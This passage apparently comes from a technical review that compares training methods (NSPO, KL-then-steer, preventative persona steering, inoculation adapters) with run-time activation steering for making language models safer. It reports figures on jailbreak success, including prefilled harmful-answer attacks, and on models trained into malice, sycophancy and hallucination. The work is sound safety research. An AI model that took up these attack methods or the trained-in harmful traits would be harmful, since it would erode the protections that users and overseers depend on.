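None of the 14 tests measures false refusal, though Llama's 2.9-point drop on AlpacaEval might be a sign of it. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of Alpaca 7B, a weak early model, so a model can get noticeably worse and still win most comparisons. The safety tests also use fixed prompts rather than attacks optimised against the trained models.

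The best evidence for the projector comes from running the same training algorithm without it. With neither the projector nor the KL penalty, the models became safe but lost much of their general ability. With the penalty alone, they kept their ability but were much less safe. Only NSPO achieved both, so the projector seems to matter more here than in AlphaEdit, where switching it off hardly changed the scores. However, the comparison includes only one weight for the penalty, which the paper gives as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. A different weight might have balanced safety and ability better.

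The details of the projector mattered little. On Qwen, raising the eigenvalue threshold from 0.0005 to 0.05 changed the GSM8K score by 0.2 points, and a projector computed only from code data preserved mathematical ability as well as one computed from mathematics data. This fits AlphaSteer's finding that activations from different subjects share most of their directions.

NSPO also needs little compute for a training method. A step took 85 seconds on Llama, compared with 81 without protection and 108 with the KL penalty, which also requires running the original model. The average experiment took about four hours on four processors.

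### Teaching a model to tolerate steering

*Steering Without Side Effects*, a paper from 2024, trains the model so that steering does less damage. In the robot's terms, this changes the arm so that the motion for the second task no longer disturbs the first. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, call the method KL-then-steer. They add a steering vector v to the model's activations while it processes an ordinary question, and train the weights to minimise the KL divergence between

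- the next-token probabilities of the new model with v added, and
- those of the original model without v.

The steering vector v is drawn from many concepts, such as crime or anger, and applied at random positive and negative strengths. Some batches are left unsteered. Training updates only a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two small matrices to each weight matrix.

If this training worked on every input, steering would have no effect. So the method depends on the training not carrying over to jailbreaks, which look different from the ordinary questions.

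Stickland and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with a vector meant to reduce harmful answers. They used disguised requests and a stronger attack that gives the model the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer to continue.

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreaks that succeed (%) | Prefilled answers that succeed (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| | 0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
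| | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4 | 90 | 6.63 |
| | 0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |

At a steering strength of 0.5, the training reduced the drop in MT-Bench score from 0.48 to 0.10 points. At 0.75, the steered model's score still dropped by 1.36 points. The steering itself prevented few attacks in either model.

The paper's headline result is a 44% reduction in successful jailbreaks from combining KL-then-steer with a second adapter trained to prefer refusals over harmful answers. In the paper's table, however, the success rate falls only from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of about a third. The refusal adapter with ordinary steering reaches 13.4%, so KL-then-steer adds no safety here, although it raises the MT-Bench score from 6.17 to 6.30.

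The training carried over to a different steering vector. When Stickland and colleagues steered the trained model against sycophancy, it adopted users' wrong suggestions less often than the original model steered at the same strength, and it answered more questions correctly.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, apply a similar idea to one part of the model. They replace the MLP at the steered layer with a trained substitute, freeze the substitute, and compute steering vectors for the new model. In tests that targeted corrigibility, the success rate of harmful requests from datasets not used in training fell from 42.5% to 14.4% on Gemma 3 4B and from 35.0% to 12.9% on Gemma 3 12B.

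### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains on data that might teach it that trait. The trainers remove the vector after training. Suppose the model starts at 0 along the trait's direction, and fitting the data requires a component of 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce 3. If the vector supplies 2, the weights need to produce only 1, and if it supplies 5, they have to produce −2. Once the vector is removed, the finished model is at 1 or −2 instead of 3.

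Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Shifting the Gradient* when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on malicious answers. On new questions, a judge model rated the malice of its answers at 91.7 out of 100 after ordinary training, 33.3 after training with a vector of strength 2, and 2.8 at strength 9. With strength 2, the model's own activations ended up further from the "evil" direction than before training. Above a strength of 1, the vector made the loss on the training data worse but continued to improve the protection, so strong vectors must do more than make the data easier to predict.

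Projecting the trait's direction out of the gradient did not give the same protection. When Grant and colleagues tried this at every layer, without a steering vector, the malice score after one epoch was 89.6 instead of 90.0. When they forced this component of the gradient to point away from the trait, the score was 0.5. Evidently the model can learn the trait even if the gradient has no component along its direction, so training has to push against the trait.

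*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar result for models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad data. Projecting the weight gradients had no effect. Removing a few directions from the activations throughout training eliminated all the harmful answers, while removing those directions only when the trained model generated text eliminated about a third of them.

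### MMLU is not enough to test it

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, compared preventative steering with run-time steering by training Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its original training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level. Doing so with run-time steering reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the model's MMLU score. With preventative steering, accuracy was 79% and the MMLU score was unaffected.

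Preventative steering can also suppress things the model should learn. When Grant and colleagues wrote the malicious training answers in capital letters, a model trained without steering used capitals for 99.4% of its text. This fell to 50.8% at a steering strength of 2, and strengths of 3 or more almost entirely prevented the model from learning to use capitals. The method hardly worked for some traits and models. On Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

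In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering also changes refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach hallucination or sycophancy, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that succeeded at strengths 0 and 3, and how strongly the model still showed the trait at strength 3.

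| Model | HarmBench, hallucination data | Hallucination left | HarmBench, sycophancy data | Sycophancy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3 → 4.4 | 77.3 | 20 → 14 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 → 22.0 | 94.6 | 8.2 → 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2 → 6.3 | 70.0 | 48 → 48 | 76.4 |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength increased, but the hallucination vector affected refusals far more than it affected hallucination. This side effect was welcome because training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, and the vector may have prevented much of that. For sycophancy, two safety tests gave different results on Qwen2.5 14B. HarmBench showed no change, but the model complied with 59% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest instead of 42%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

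Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested whether such methods can suppress one trait while the model learns another from the same data. In one of nine experiments, a model had to learn to answer in French from examples of dangerous sports advice, without becoming harmful in general. The best existing methods included preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training. A KL penalty on neutral text did worst, because it also limits the wanted change. The researchers' own method, which replaces the vector with a frozen adapter trained on the unwanted trait, did somewhat better on average, but with wide margins of error.

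### Protection at run time or in training

NSPO adds refusals, KL-then-steer prepares a model for later steering, and preventative steering keeps a trait from developing, so their scores aren't comparable. But anyone choosing between them and run-time steering faces similar practical trade-offs.

| | Run-time steering | KL-then-steer | Preventative steering | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the strength | At any time, for each prompt | At any time, for each prompt | New training run | New training run |
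| Undoing it | Switch off the vector | Switch off the vector and remove the adapter | Restore the old weights | Restore the old weights |
| Extra training | None | One adapter | Almost none if fine-tuning is planned anyway | Reinforcement learning |
| Data | Contrasting examples | Contrasting examples and ordinary questions | Contrasting examples and the fine-tuning data | 11,000 safety samples and 1,000 general ones |
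| Extra work per answer | Adding a vector | Adding a vector | None | None |

Run-time steering suits a behaviour that has to change quickly or for only some users, such as a response to a new jailbreak. Training makes more sense for a lasting change, since it can avoid much of the loss of fluency and accuracy that strong steering causes. But if a side effect appears after release, the company can't turn down the strength of the change as it could with steering.

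All three training methods are less predictable on inputs unlike their training data. NSPO provides no guarantee for activations outside the recorded space. Grant and colleagues found that most of the malice that remained after preventative steering disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. Results with one system prompt may therefore not hold with another.

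KL-then-steer works only on jailbreaks that are unlike its training data, since steering wouldn't affect them otherwise. Steering may therefore also have its full side effects on harmless requests in an unusual format. A gate can avoid some of this without any training. Stickland and colleagues steered the original Llama 2 only on prompts that a separate safety classifier flagged, and it did about as well as the KL-then-steer model did when steered on every prompt. The classifier flagged none of the MT-Bench questions, but it roughly doubled the memory required and missed 30% of the prompts in the jailbreak test, some of which were not clearly harmful.
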